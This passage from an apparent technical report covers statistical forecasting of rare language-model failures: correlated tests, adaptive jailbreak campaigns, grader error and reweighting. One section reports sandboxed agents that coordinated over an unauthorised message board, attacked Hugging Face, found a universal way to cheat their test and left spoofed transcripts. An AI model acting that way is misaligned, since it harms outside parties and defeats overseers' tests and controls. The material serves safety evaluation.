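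This is because a clean run of tests has two possible explanations. The program may be very reliable and the tests independent, but a program that fails once in 100,000 uses has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. Or the program may be slightly worse than required and the tests perfectly correlated, in which case a clean run of any length has a probability of about 99.99%. After enough successes, the second explanation fits the results far better, even if it seemed unlikely at the start.

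The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that perfect correlation occurs only when the program is unreliable. A reasonable assessor need not lose confidence after the tests. If she thought perfect correlation equally likely for reliable and unreliable programs, her confidence would end up at about 75%, where it began, and she would have learned almost nothing from the million tests.

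If the assessor were instead 75% sure that the program had no faults at all, the minimum confidence would rise towards 94%. Salako and Zhao consider the possibility of no faults for simple safety systems in nuclear power plants, but not for autonomous vehicles, which rely on machine learning. Believing in it is even harder to justify for a language model that generates its replies partly at random.

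Ordinary mistakes can produce nearly perfect correlation. The test cases might all be unusually easy, or the method for detecting failures might miss them every time, as an AI grader can with some kinds of deception.

Surprisingly, a few failures can support more confidence than none. Perfectly correlated tests would all have the same outcome, so a mix of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. Further successes can therefore raise the assessor's confidence towards certainty. In Salako and Zhao's example of autonomous vehicles, the minimum confidence eventually falls if the vehicles have had no failures but rises if they have had a few. Gaining that confidence takes much more testing, however, and each additional failure adds to the amount needed. If the assessor strongly suspected positive correlation from the beginning, isolated failures can leave the minimum confidence at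 zero however many successes follow.

Even a small doubt about independence can greatly raise the upper limit on the failure rate. In another of their examples, a program passes 100,000 tests. If the results are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the program's failure rate is below 0.0047%. If the assessor assigns a prior probability of just 0.35% to positive correlation, the limit rises to 10%, about 2,100 times as high. Believing that the results are negatively correlated, as they might be if a tester alternates hard and easy cases, has almost no effect when no test fails.

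The Klotz model simplifies by linking each outcome directly only to the one before and keeping λ constant. Linked queries to a chatbot may be days apart, with thousands of unrelated ones between them. A tester who knows which queries share a source can group them, but some links may be impossible to detect.

### The extremal index

Forecasts of worst-query risk need a different correction, because they concern the highest elicitation probability and not the number of failed replies. If F(u) is the share of queries that score u or less, the highest of n independent scores is at most u with probability F(u)ⁿ, as before. For many kinds of dependent sequence, the probability is instead close to

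P(highest score ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(θn)

when n is large and u is high. Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, calls θ, a number between 0 and 1, the *extremal index*. The maximum of n dependent draws behaves like the maximum of θn independent ones.

Usually, θ is 1 divided by the average number of very high values in a cluster. *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each value is the largest of three consecutive random numbers. So a very large random number appears three times in a row, and θ is 1/3. If queries come in clusters of 20 near-copies with almost the same elicitation probability, θ is 1/20.

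In the earlier Gumbel-tail forecast with a slope of −5, the worst-query risk among a million independent queries was about 10%. With clusters of 20, the million queries count as only 50,000 independent ones. The forecast score falls by log 20 divided by 5, or 0.60, from −0.84 to −1.44, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 1.5%. Clusters of 100 would lower the probability to 0.3%. Clusters of 1,000 would leave it at 0.01%, the highest probability in the original test, because the deployment would contain no more distinct queries than the test did.

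The fall from 10% to 1.5% makes the deployment look safer than it is. Users send the riskiest query 20 times, so there is about a 26% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful reply.

The correction also assumes that the test queries were independent, as they were in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. If test and deployment queries cluster to the same degree, θ reduces the effective number of queries in both by the same factor. The deployment still has 1,000 times as many independent queries as the test, so the forecast needs no correction for θ. But the tester may be unable to make the forecast, because the ten highest scores could all come from copies of one query, and ten identical points do not determine a line.

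Leadbetter's theory has two main conditions. The sequence must be stationary, meaning its statistical pattern does not change over time. Queries far apart must also be nearly independent, at least in whether they produce very high scores. Deployed traffic can break both conditions. A jailbreak that spreads online for a week changes the pattern, and an application that uses one template all year links queries months apart. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) replaces the single index with one that varies over time, but a developer would have to predict how it will vary.

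Even under these conditions, θ may be zero or may not exist, and Leadbetter gives examples of both. If θ is zero, the maximum grows more slowly than it would for any fixed fraction of n independent draws, so θn cannot serve as an effective number of independent draws. *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) points out that the link between θ and average cluster size also has exceptions.

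For language models, the hardest part may be deciding what counts as a near-copy. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could raise its elicitation probability from almost zero to 28%. If only one of 20 versions of a request has a high elicitation probability, the very high scores do not cluster, and θ is close to 1. A developer who assumed θ was 1/20 because the 20 texts looked alike would then make the forecast too low. To estimate θ, the developer has to measure how often high elicitation probabilities occur together, not just how similar the texts are.

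### Test runs that were not isolated

Evaluators often try to make runs independent by keeping them apart. In July 2026, this failed on a large scale at OpenAI when AI agents in a test of hacking skills communicated with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

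About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it), used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to a summary of METR's findings in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

Across the 1,200 runs, 58% of agents joined the attack. The agents exchanged messages, so the runs were not independent and the usual margin of error, about three percentage points, does not apply. A few early decisions could have influenced hundreds of later ones, and a second set of 1,200 runs might have produced no attack or an even larger one. In the worst case, the whole test amounts to a single observation. The figures also do not show how many agents would have attacked alone, which a developer needs to know to forecast the behaviour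 of agents that really are isolated.

The messages could also have distorted the test's results before the attack. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. Once agents can share such a discovery, many successful runs may reflect one discovery rather than many. Transcripts may not reveal that runs are linked, since noze reports that 7% of those the investigators examined were spoofed.

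### When one failure causes others

If a developer knows the correct per-query failure rate but wrongly treats linked queries as independent, the forecast overstates the chance of at least one failure and understates the size of a burst. In the example with λ at 0.9, the developer would expect a 63% chance of at least one failure, but the true figure is 9.5%. When failures did occur, the developer would expect one or two and see about ten. This error is on the side of caution for a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens, but it is dangerous for harms that a company can handle one at a time and not in large numbers.

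All of this holds the failure rate fixed and changes only how the failures are grouped. But when one failure causes others, the rate itself rises. Suppose each failure triggers R further failures on average, and each of those does the same. One initial failure then leads to a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

failures, provided R is less than 1. If R is 0.5, the total is two, and if R is 0.9, it is ten. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the failures may keep spreading until they run out of agents or someone intervenes.

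A test of isolated agents measures only the initial failures. If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on its own, the forecast is 1.2 failures, with a 70% chance of at least one. If the deployed agents can exchange messages and each failure directly triggers an average of 0.9 more (R = 0.9), the expected number rises to about 12. The chance of at least one failure is still 70%, because no earlier failure can trigger the first one.

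## When attackers learn from their failures

A refusal can lead to a later failure if the person who received it learns from it and tries again. An *adaptive attacker* chooses each attempt based on earlier results, and a *campaign* is one attacker's whole sequence of attempts at one goal. The simulated attackers in the study by Jones and colleagues never used earlier results, so the study's forecasts do not cover adaptive campaigns. To forecast the harm from persistent attackers, a developer needs to estimate the chance that a whole campaign succeeds, which can be far higher or lower than the success rate of single attempts suggests.

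### Repeated attempts at a constant chance

Suppose an attacker makes N independent attempts, each with probability p of success. The formula for aggregate risk then becomes

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example with p at 1%, meaning the model refuses a request 99% of the time. The chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400.

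This formula assumes that p is the same for every goal and at every attempt. A more general version needs neither assumption. Let pₖ be the probability that attempt k succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed. Then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N),

even if the attempts depend on one another. If pₖ falls during a campaign, a forecast based on first attempts is too high, and if pₖ rises, the forecast is too low.

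### Easy and hard targets

pₖ can fall because some targets (harmful requests that the attacker wants the model to answer) are harder than others. Suppose that the model answers one target in ten on 10% of attempts and never answers the other nine. The average success rate is still 1%, but 400 attempts on each target would succeed for only 10% of targets. Each failure makes it more likely that the target is one the model never answers. After 20 failures on the same target, the chance that the next attempt succeeds has dropped from 1% to 0.13%.

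An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can avoid this by picking a new target at random for each attempt. Each attempt then has an independent 1% chance of success, so the formula that assumes a constant chance is exact.

| Attempts | New target each time | Same target each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 90 | 60% | 10% |
| 400 | 98% | 10% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, work out both cases for targets that vary more smoothly. They assume that success rates across targets follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, give an average success rate of α/(α + β). If an attacker makes N attempts on every target, the share that remains unbroken is roughly

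C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. When α is small, many targets have very low success rates, and the unbroken share shrinks slowly. It also follows from their model that after k failures on one target, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + k).

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4, which gives an average success rate of 9.1% per attempt. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds against a single random target is 74% after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000. If each attempt has a new target, the chance is more than 99.9% after 100 attempts. The researchers also add a version in which no attempt can succeed against some targets, so the chance of success levels off below 100%, as it does at 10% in the simple example.

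Feng and colleagues extend the model to a stream of queries in which only a share h is hostile. Only hostile queries count as attempts, so N queries contain about hN attempts. If one query in 10,000 is hostile, a million queries contain about 100 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is again about 74% if every attempt has the same target and over 99.9% if each has a new one. Their printed formula for new targets omits h, so it holds only if N counts just the hostile queries.

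A large service has many attackers with different goals, so the chance that someone gets something harmful is closer to the case of new targets. The single-target case matters more for the most dangerous requests, where a developer wants to know whether a determined person will get one particular answer.

### What repeated attempts achieve in practice

Feng and colleagues ran three automated attacks against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, both now old models, with many attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. Two automatic graders judged the answers. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 66.9% of the requests within 200 attempts. If every request had the same success rate, that rate would be 0.55% per attempt, and the attack would succeed on 99.6% of the requests within 1,000 attempts. The measured figure was 75.2%. A second attack succeeded on 83.3% of the requests within 200 attempts.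 Under the same assumption, it would succeed on over 99.9% within 1,000, but the measured figure was 92.6%.

Estimating a separate success rate for each request and applying the constant formula to each one causes the opposite error. Across the 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, this method used 100 attempts per request to predict success within 1,000. Its predictions were off by 12.0 percentage points on average and never exceeded the measured figure. The error comes from requests with no successes in the 100 attempts, because the method assumes that attacks on them will never succeed. If attacks on a request succeed once in 200 attempts on average, there is a 61% chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 99.3% chance of at least one in 1,000.

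Fitting a beta distribution to all the requests together reduced the average error to 1.7 points, because the fit allows for requests that rarely succeed and have not yet done so. However, the extrapolation was only tenfold. A larger one would depend more on whether some requests never succeed, and 100 attempts cannot distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero.

The experiment also showed that a developer who ranks attacks by their first-attempt success rates can prioritize the wrong one. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

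### Learning during a campaign

The attempts in that study were independent, so pₖ could only fall as the easy targets dropped out. An adaptive attacker may be able to raise it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of success starts at 1 in 10,000 and grows smoothly, doubling every 20 attempts.

| Attempts | Success without learning | Success with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
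| 100 | 1.0% | 8.4% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 40% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 95% |

The attacker's second hundred attempts matter far more than the first. Together, the 200 attempts are as effective as about 30,000 independent attempts at the starting rate, so a developer who counts them as 200 queries from a fixed distribution underestimates their effect about 150-fold.

Short tests would not reveal the problem. Over the first 20 attempts, the average success rate is 1.4 in 10,000. A tester who measured that rate perfectly and put it into the constant-rate formula would forecast a 2.8% chance of success over 200 attempts, when the true chance is 95%.

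No real attacker improves this steadily forever. Progress might stop after the attacker has tried the obvious ideas, or come in one jump when something works. The example shows how much a campaign's success depends on the attacker's learning rate, but a forecaster has to estimate that rate from evidence.

### Adaptive attempts compared with independent ones

The evidence seems at first to conflict. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that an automated attacker with ten turns to learn from feedback did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had originally seemed to stop nearly every attack.

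Both results can hold because the two studies made different comparisons. Kramár and colleagues compared learning from failed attempts with independent repeats, using the same number of attempts for each. Nasr and colleagues compared strong attacks, designed for each defence, with the fixed or weaker attacks in the original evaluations. They did not test whether the same effort spent on independent repeats would have worked as well. Some of the stronger attacks' advantage may have come from greater resources or a better starting point rather than from feedback during the campaign.

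Ten turns may also be too few to detect learning. In the numerical example, an attacker succeeds within ten attempts 0.12% of the time with learning and 0.10% without it, a difference that almost no experiment could detect. Yet at the same rate of learning, the attacker is nearly certain to succeed within 200 attempts.

Learning from feedback can even be a disadvantage, because an attacker who keeps revising one failed idea may try a narrower range of attacks than one who starts fresh each time. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) partly supports this. As trained attackers grew more successful, they became less varied by one measure, but not by a measure based on wording.

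Neither study measures how quickly real attackers improve over a long campaign, which a forecast would need. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A success rate above 90% under those conditions is a reason to distrust a reassuring test against a fixed list of attacks, but it does not show what share of the attackers among a developer's own users would succeed.

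### When a working attack spreads

A campaign can also help other attackers. If its author publishes a prompt that works, later attackers can start from it. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Together they would get about ten harmful replies. If one of them then shares a prompt that works half the time, and all 1,000 try it once, they would get about 500 more.

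As with other copied prompts, this happens only if the elicitation probability is high, and a prompt that worked once may have worked by luck. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts an attack on a request as successful only if all of k attempts succeed. With ten attempts, an attack that works half the time has about a 0.1% chance of passing, compared with about 90% for one that works 99% of the time.

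A single success is still some evidence that an attack is reliable. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, an attempt on a random target has a 9.1% chance of success, but after one success on a target, another attempt on it has a 26% chance. Most second attempts would still fail. To estimate how much harm a published attack could do, a developer should send it many times and measure its elicitation probability directly.

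Sharing an attack links the campaigns of different users. An attacker who starts with someone else's discovery is more likely to succeed on the first attempt than anyone in a test run before that discovery. A forecast based on that test then predicts too few harmful replies, even if it allowed for learning within each campaign.

### Bans, patches and attackers who give up

Long campaigns are also easier to notice. *LaCache* (2026), which studies attacks on a system that reuses stored answers, points out that making around a hundred attempts would expose an attacker to ordinary monitoring of request rates and duplicates. This is a different kind of attack, but anyone who sends a model many similar requests faces the same trade-off between making more attempts and avoiding notice.

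Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a probability b that the developer bans the attacker. If the chance of success stays constant and the attacker would otherwise continue indefinitely, the campaign succeeds with probability

p/(p + b − pb).

With p at 1% and b at 5%, this is 17%. Bans affect the attacker who learns even more, because they tend to end the campaign before the chance of success has grown much.

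| Chance of a ban after each failure | Constant 1% chance, up to 400 attempts | Learning from 1 in 10,000, up to 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 95% |
| 2% | 34% | 6% |
| 5% | 17% | 0.6% |

In the learning example, the chance of success grows by about 3.5% of its current value with each attempt. A 5% chance of a ban removes attackers faster than the remaining ones improve, but a 2% chance does not. Attackers who lose interest affect the figures in the same way as banned ones, so b can stand for both. However, an attacker who returns under a new account keeps what they learned from earlier attempts, and the true b for that person is lower than it appears from the developer's records.

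A rate limit of 20 attempts a day still allows a campaign of 200 attempts, but spreads it over ten days. That reduces the number of attempts in any one week and gives the developer more time to notice them.

A patch can undo what an attacker has learned. If the developer changes the model's safeguards after 100 attempts and the attacker has to start again from a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the overall chance of success across 200 attempts falls from 95% to 16%. It would fall much less if the patch blocked only one wording, because most of the attacker's knowledge might still apply.

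### Why a campaign counts as one trial

Kaur argues that when an adaptive attacker fails 100 times in a row, the whole campaign is a single trial, because the attacker chose each attempt in response to the ones before. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. Counting each attempt as a separate safe result would make the sample size 100 times too large.

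An expert who makes 3,000 attempts without success has run one failed campaign. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only a campaign success rate above 95%. Thirty separate failed campaigns of 100 attempts each would rule out a success rate above about 9.5%, for campaigns of that kind and length.

The restriction on length is important because a forecast for longer campaigns can be badly wrong. Suppose a tester runs the thirty campaigns, sees no success and treats them as 3,000 independent attempts. The upper limit on p is then about 0.1%, and the constant formula gives an upper limit of 18% on the chance of success in a campaign of 200 attempts. But thirty attackers who learned at the rate in the earlier example would all fail in their first 100 attempts about 7% of the time, so the clean result would not be especially surprising. Each of these attackers would have a 95% chance of success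 within 200 attempts, far above the 18% limit.

Although a campaign is only one trial, it can be strong evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A campaign is therefore nine times as likely to fail against the acceptable model as against the unsafe one. To get equally strong evidence from fixed prompts that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure.

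The result is much less informative if the campaign also succeeds 85% of the time against an acceptable model. Even five failed campaigns would then be weaker evidence than the single failure in the first case. A tester therefore needs to know how often the procedure succeeds against models with the dangerous capability and against acceptable ones. Kaur recommends measuring the first rate on a reference model known to have the capability, and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

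The choice of unit also matters in simpler tests. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, an early model that Kaur discusses, reports that four of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, with five responses sampled for each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. A forecast should use the rate per response for users who ask once and the rate over several responses for users who retry. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting results both per attempt and over the whole series, along with how varied the attempts were.

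### How a grader's mistakes add up

A long campaign gives the grader as many chances to make a mistake as it gives the attacker to succeed. If an automatic grader wrongly marks a harmless answer as harmful with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success over N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

This is the repeated-attempt formula with f in place of p. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a grader that mislabels 1% of harmless answers as harmful. With 50 attempts per request, it would count about 39.5% of requests as successful attacks even if the model never gave a harmful answer. With 400 attempts, it would count 98%, the same figure as for a model that really fails 1% of the time.

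A grader's false positives inflate the estimated risk most when failures are rare. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the grader marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful. An attacker's true chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts is about 1%, but the measured chance is about 10%.

Over a long series of attempts, missed successes distort the measured success rate less than false positives do. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the grader misses half of those answers, the measured success rate after 1,000 attempts is still over 99%, because the grader usually has several harmful answers to find and needs to find only one. False positives accumulate, so measurements over many attempts tend to be too high.

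An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how far graders can disagree. They sent 50 unchanged requests from AdvBench to Llama 2-7B, a small and now old model, and collected 100 answers to each. With one answer per request, all three graders reported no successes. With 100 answers, a search for refusal phrases reported success on 100% of requests, a trained classifier on 80%, and a language model with a detailed scoring guide on 50%. Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent. An informal review by hand found real success on about 42% of requests.

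If the review is roughly right, repetition clearly revealed harmful answers that a single attempt had missed. But more than half of the apparent successes under the phrase search were probably false. Feng and colleagues' results depended less on the grader, though one attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 97.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts according to one grader and 88.0% according to the other.

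Adaptive attackers can make the problem worse. If the same grader guides the attack and measures its success, an automated attacker may learn to produce answers that the grader counts as successes even though they contain nothing useful. The measured rate would then rise during the campaign, just as it would if the attacker were learning to defeat the model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate grader for the final result where possible. When there are few apparent successes, it is also practical to check them by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did.

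### When the forecast is too low and when it is too high

Differences between targets lower the success rate as a campaign goes on, while learning raises it. In the beta model, the chance of breaking a target that has withstood every attempt so far roughly halves each time the number of failures doubles, so it falls by about half between the hundredth and two-hundredth attempts. An attacker whose skill doubles every 20 attempts improves 32-fold over the same stretch, which easily outweighs the fall. If skill grows by only a few per cent, the success rate still falls. Even a fast learner's success may level off, because learning cannot help against a target that no attempt will ever break.

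A forecast based on first attempts is therefore too low when attackers persist, improve quickly enough to make progress on hard targets, and share what they find before the developer can fix it. It is too high when attackers repeat the same few ideas on hard targets, stop early, or are banned faster than they improve. Unchecked grader errors also raise the forecast.

A few persistent attackers can determine whether a forecast is too low or too high. Suppose 1,000 attackers all learn at the rate in the earlier example, and 990 give up after ten attempts while the other ten continue to 200. They make 11,900 attempts in all, so a developer who assumes the success rate stays at its starting value of 1 in 10,000 forecasts about 1.2 successful campaigns. The true expected number is about 10.7, nine times the forecast, and the ten persistent attackers account for 9.5 of it. With a 5% chance of a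 ban after each failure, the expected number drops to about 1.0, and the same forecast is slightly too high.

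## Correcting a forecast for the traffic it will meet

A developer who knows how test queries differ from those the model will receive after release can sometimes correct the forecast without repeating the test. The simplest correction is *reweighting*, in which the developer measures the failure rate for each kind of query, then averages the rates, weighting each by that kind's expected share of queries after release.

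*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat photos and 100 dog photos measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cat photos and 900 dog photos measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on random photos taken there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs by the real ratio.

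### Two kinds of query

Suppose a tester sends a language model 5,000 queries of kind A, with no failures, and 5,000 of kind B, with 50 failures. The pooled failure rate is 0.5%. If B makes up only 1% of deployed traffic, the share-times-rate formula gives

0.99 × 0% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.01%,

so the pooled rate is 50 times too high.

The new estimate's standard error, about 0.0014%, understates its uncertainty. Getting a standard error that small would normally take some 500,000 queries drawn at random from the traffic. The calculation treats A's failure rate as exactly zero because the test found no failures, but zero failures in 5,000 queries rule out only rates above about 0.06% at 95% confidence. A could therefore contribute up to six times as much to the overall rate as B is estimated to.

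The next table shows the estimate for different shares of B. The upper limit combines the 95% limits for the two kinds.

| B's share of traffic | Reweighted estimate | Upper limit | Part of the limit due to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.061% | 98% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.072% | 82% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.12% | 47% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.30% | 16% |

When B is rare, more tests of B barely lower the upper limit on the overall failure rate, even though every known failure came from B. If the tester had instead sent 9,000 A queries and 1,000 B queries and found the same failure rates, the upper limit would be 0.05% with B at 1% of traffic. Lowering A's limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 A queries without a failure. A red team has good reason to concentrate on B, but its results are little help in estimating the overall rate if nobody has tested A thoroughly.

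Testing each kind of query separately can also correct a forecast of worst-query risk. In the earlier example, one query in 10,000 was of a rare, dangerous kind, and a forecast from the common kind alone gave a worst-query risk of 5.4% among a million queries. A tester who knew about the rare kind could fit a separate line to it and extrapolate to the 100 such queries expected in a million, which gives the correct figure of about 40%.

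### Importance weights

The same method works without sorting queries into kinds. Let E(x) be the probability of query x under the evaluation distribution and D(x) its probability under the deployment distribution. The query's *importance weight* is

w(x) = D(x)/E(x).

If p(x) is the elicitation probability, the average of w(x)p(x) over the evaluation distribution is the sum of E(x) × D(x)/E(x) × p(x) over all queries. E(x) cancels, which leaves the sum of D(x)p(x), the per-query rate in deployment. In the two-kind example, A queries have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and B queries have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Fifty failures weighted at 0.02 each add up to 1, and dividing by 10,000 queries again gives 0.01%. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura, 2024) describes the many uses of this ratio, including training a model on one distribution to use it on another.

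In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive a deployment-weighted score for language models. They assume that the benchmark contains every kind of query that occurs in deployment, and that the model performs equally well on a given kind in both places. Their experiments cover the success rates for separate kinds of query but not the deployment-weighted score.

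They also offer a way to measure those separate rates with fewer expert labels. An AI judge scores every answer, and experts label only a random few. The method uses the difference between the judge's average on the labelled answers and its average on all answers of the same kind. A consistent bias in the judge affects both averages equally, so it does not bias the result. On eight benchmarks, the method improved efficiency by a factor of 2.7 to 11. The benchmarks measure ordinary correctness, so the gain for rare failures is unknown.

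Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) show in *AMLworld-Compact* how much weighting can change a result. They started with about a million simulated bank transfers, of which 0.12% were part of money laundering. Asking a language model about every transfer would be expensive, so they kept all 1,251 illicit transfers and sampled 2,502 legitimate ones. They weighted each sampled transfer by one divided by its chance of selection.

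Without weights, 32% to 34% of the transfers that seven language models flagged were illicit. With weights, the figure fell to about 0.12%, roughly what a program would get by flagging every transfer. The models may have done badly partly because the prompts did not clearly identify which transfer to judge. Weighting would be just as necessary with better prompts.

The sample was 271 times smaller than the full set, but its estimates were uncertain. Nitarach and colleagues checked the method on conventional classifiers whose scores on the full set they knew. Their estimates of F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, had typical errors of at most 2.6 percentage points, yet the 95% confidence intervals were 27 to 55 points wide on average. An evaluator without the full results would have only the wide interval to judge how far off an estimate might be.

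### Missing queries and huge weights

Importance weighting cannot correct for queries that the test could never include, because E(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. It also works badly when a few queries have very large weights. Suppose a red team's test set contains 9,990 jailbreaks and 10 ordinary questions, but 99.9% of deployed queries are ordinary. Each ordinary question then has a weight of 999, and each jailbreak has a weight of about 0.001. A single failure on an ordinary question raises the estimated failure rate by ten percentage points. If the model fails on none of the ten, the test rules out only failure rates above 26% on ordinary questions, which make up almost all of the traffic.

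The *effective sample size* measures this loss. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) takes its formula from Kish (1965). The formula is the same as the one for the effective number of users, with weights in place of query counts. It gives about 10 for the red team's 10,000 queries and about 5,100, or roughly half the sample, for the two-kind example. According to *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020), a ratio of one half means that the weighted estimate is about as good as one from half as many queries drawn directly from the target distribution.

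The effective sample size is only a rough guide, because its formula ignores where the failures occur. It also does not reveal whether the test is missing a kind of query. If the test contains only A queries, they all have the same weight and the effective sample size equals the full sample size, even if B queries cause all the failures in deployment.

Developers rarely know D(x) and E(x) for individual queries, so they may train a model to estimate the ratio. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) warns that such a model can assign very large weights to rare samples and make the average unstable. Capping the weights would make the estimate vary less. But in the red team's case, a cap would also reduce the influence of ordinary questions, which make up nearly all the traffic, and so move the estimate back towards the failure rate on jailbreaks.

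### When the shares are uncertain

A developer often knows only a range for the share of each kind of traffic. With two kinds, the overall failure rate changes linearly with B's share, so the highest and lowest rates occur at the ends of B's range. If B could make up anywhere from 0.5% to 5% of traffic, the reweighted estimate runs from 0.005% to 0.05%. With more kinds, the highest overall rate comes from assigning as much traffic as the ranges allow to the kinds with the highest failure rates.

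If the developer has a log of past queries, the *imprecise Dirichlet model* can provide the ranges. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include it in a method for assessing groups of AI agents. If m of M logged queries are of kind k, the expected share of that kind lies between

m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s).

The constant s works like a number of imaginary extra queries. The lower end of the range is the share of kind k if none of the extra queries are of that kind, and the upper end is the share if all of them are. With s = 2 and 10 queries of kind B in a log of 1,000, the range for B's share is 1.0% to 1.2%.

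This range is too narrow to use as a margin of error. It shows how much the estimate depends on prior assumptions, but not how much the count of ten could vary by chance. An ordinary 95% interval for 10 in 1,000 is about 0.5% to 1.8%.

The method can usefully warn a developer about a kind of query they have thought of but never seen. If none of the 1,000 queries are of that kind, the range for its share of traffic is 0% to 0.2%. If the model might fail on every such query, this kind could add up to 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which is 20 times the estimate in the two-kind example.

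In their own case study, Tunctürk and colleagues assumed a mix of requests instead of using the formula. Three AI models read web pages about nine chemicals and listed the official hazard warnings, ten times per chemical, and a majority vote combined the lists. The assumed mix was 20% requests about chemicals with one warning and 80% requests about chemicals with several. The researchers estimated the combined system's failure rate at 3.6% to 6.2%, a range 2.6 percentage points wide. Letting the 20% share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range to 3.8 points.

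The choice of what to count as a test mattered far more. Repeated runs on the same chemical tend to agree, so the researchers redid the calculation, counting each chemical once. The range widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%, and better information about the mix would have done little to narrow it.

Tunctürk and colleagues extend HIP-LLM, a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. Both groups report a range of failure rates for a stated mix of traffic. A company that later measures a different mix can recalculate the range without repeating the tests.

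In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) continuously correct their failure forecast for simulated self-driving cars that move to a new city. They sort driving situations into 200 kinds and use data from the whole fleet to update each kind's share of the total. For a kind with t successful tests and no failures, they estimate the failure rate as 1/(t + 2). They multiply each kind's rate by its current share and add the results to get the overall failure rate, which they use to calculate the risk of an accident.

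Suppose kind A has 5,000 successful tests and makes up 99% of use, while kind C has 100 successful tests and makes up 1%. The estimated failure rate is about 0.03%. If C grows to 10% of use, the estimate rises to 0.12%, even though no test has failed. Another 760 successful tests of C would bring it back to 0.03%. These estimates are averages over possible failure rates. The 95% upper limits would be about three times as high.

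Haensel and colleagues found that a fixed number of extra tests did not always keep the risk below the chosen limit when their simulated cars changed cities. They therefore added more tests whenever the calculated risk exceeded that limit, concentrating on the kinds whose shares had grown. When no failures are expected, their method divides the testing budget roughly in proportion to the square root of each kind's share. For shares of 99% and 1%, that means about ten tests of the common kind for every test of the rare one.

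In this method, an unforeseen situation has a recorded share of almost zero, so it adds almost nothing to the calculated risk until cars encounter it. The method can adjust quickly when use changes, but it cannot predict the change.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

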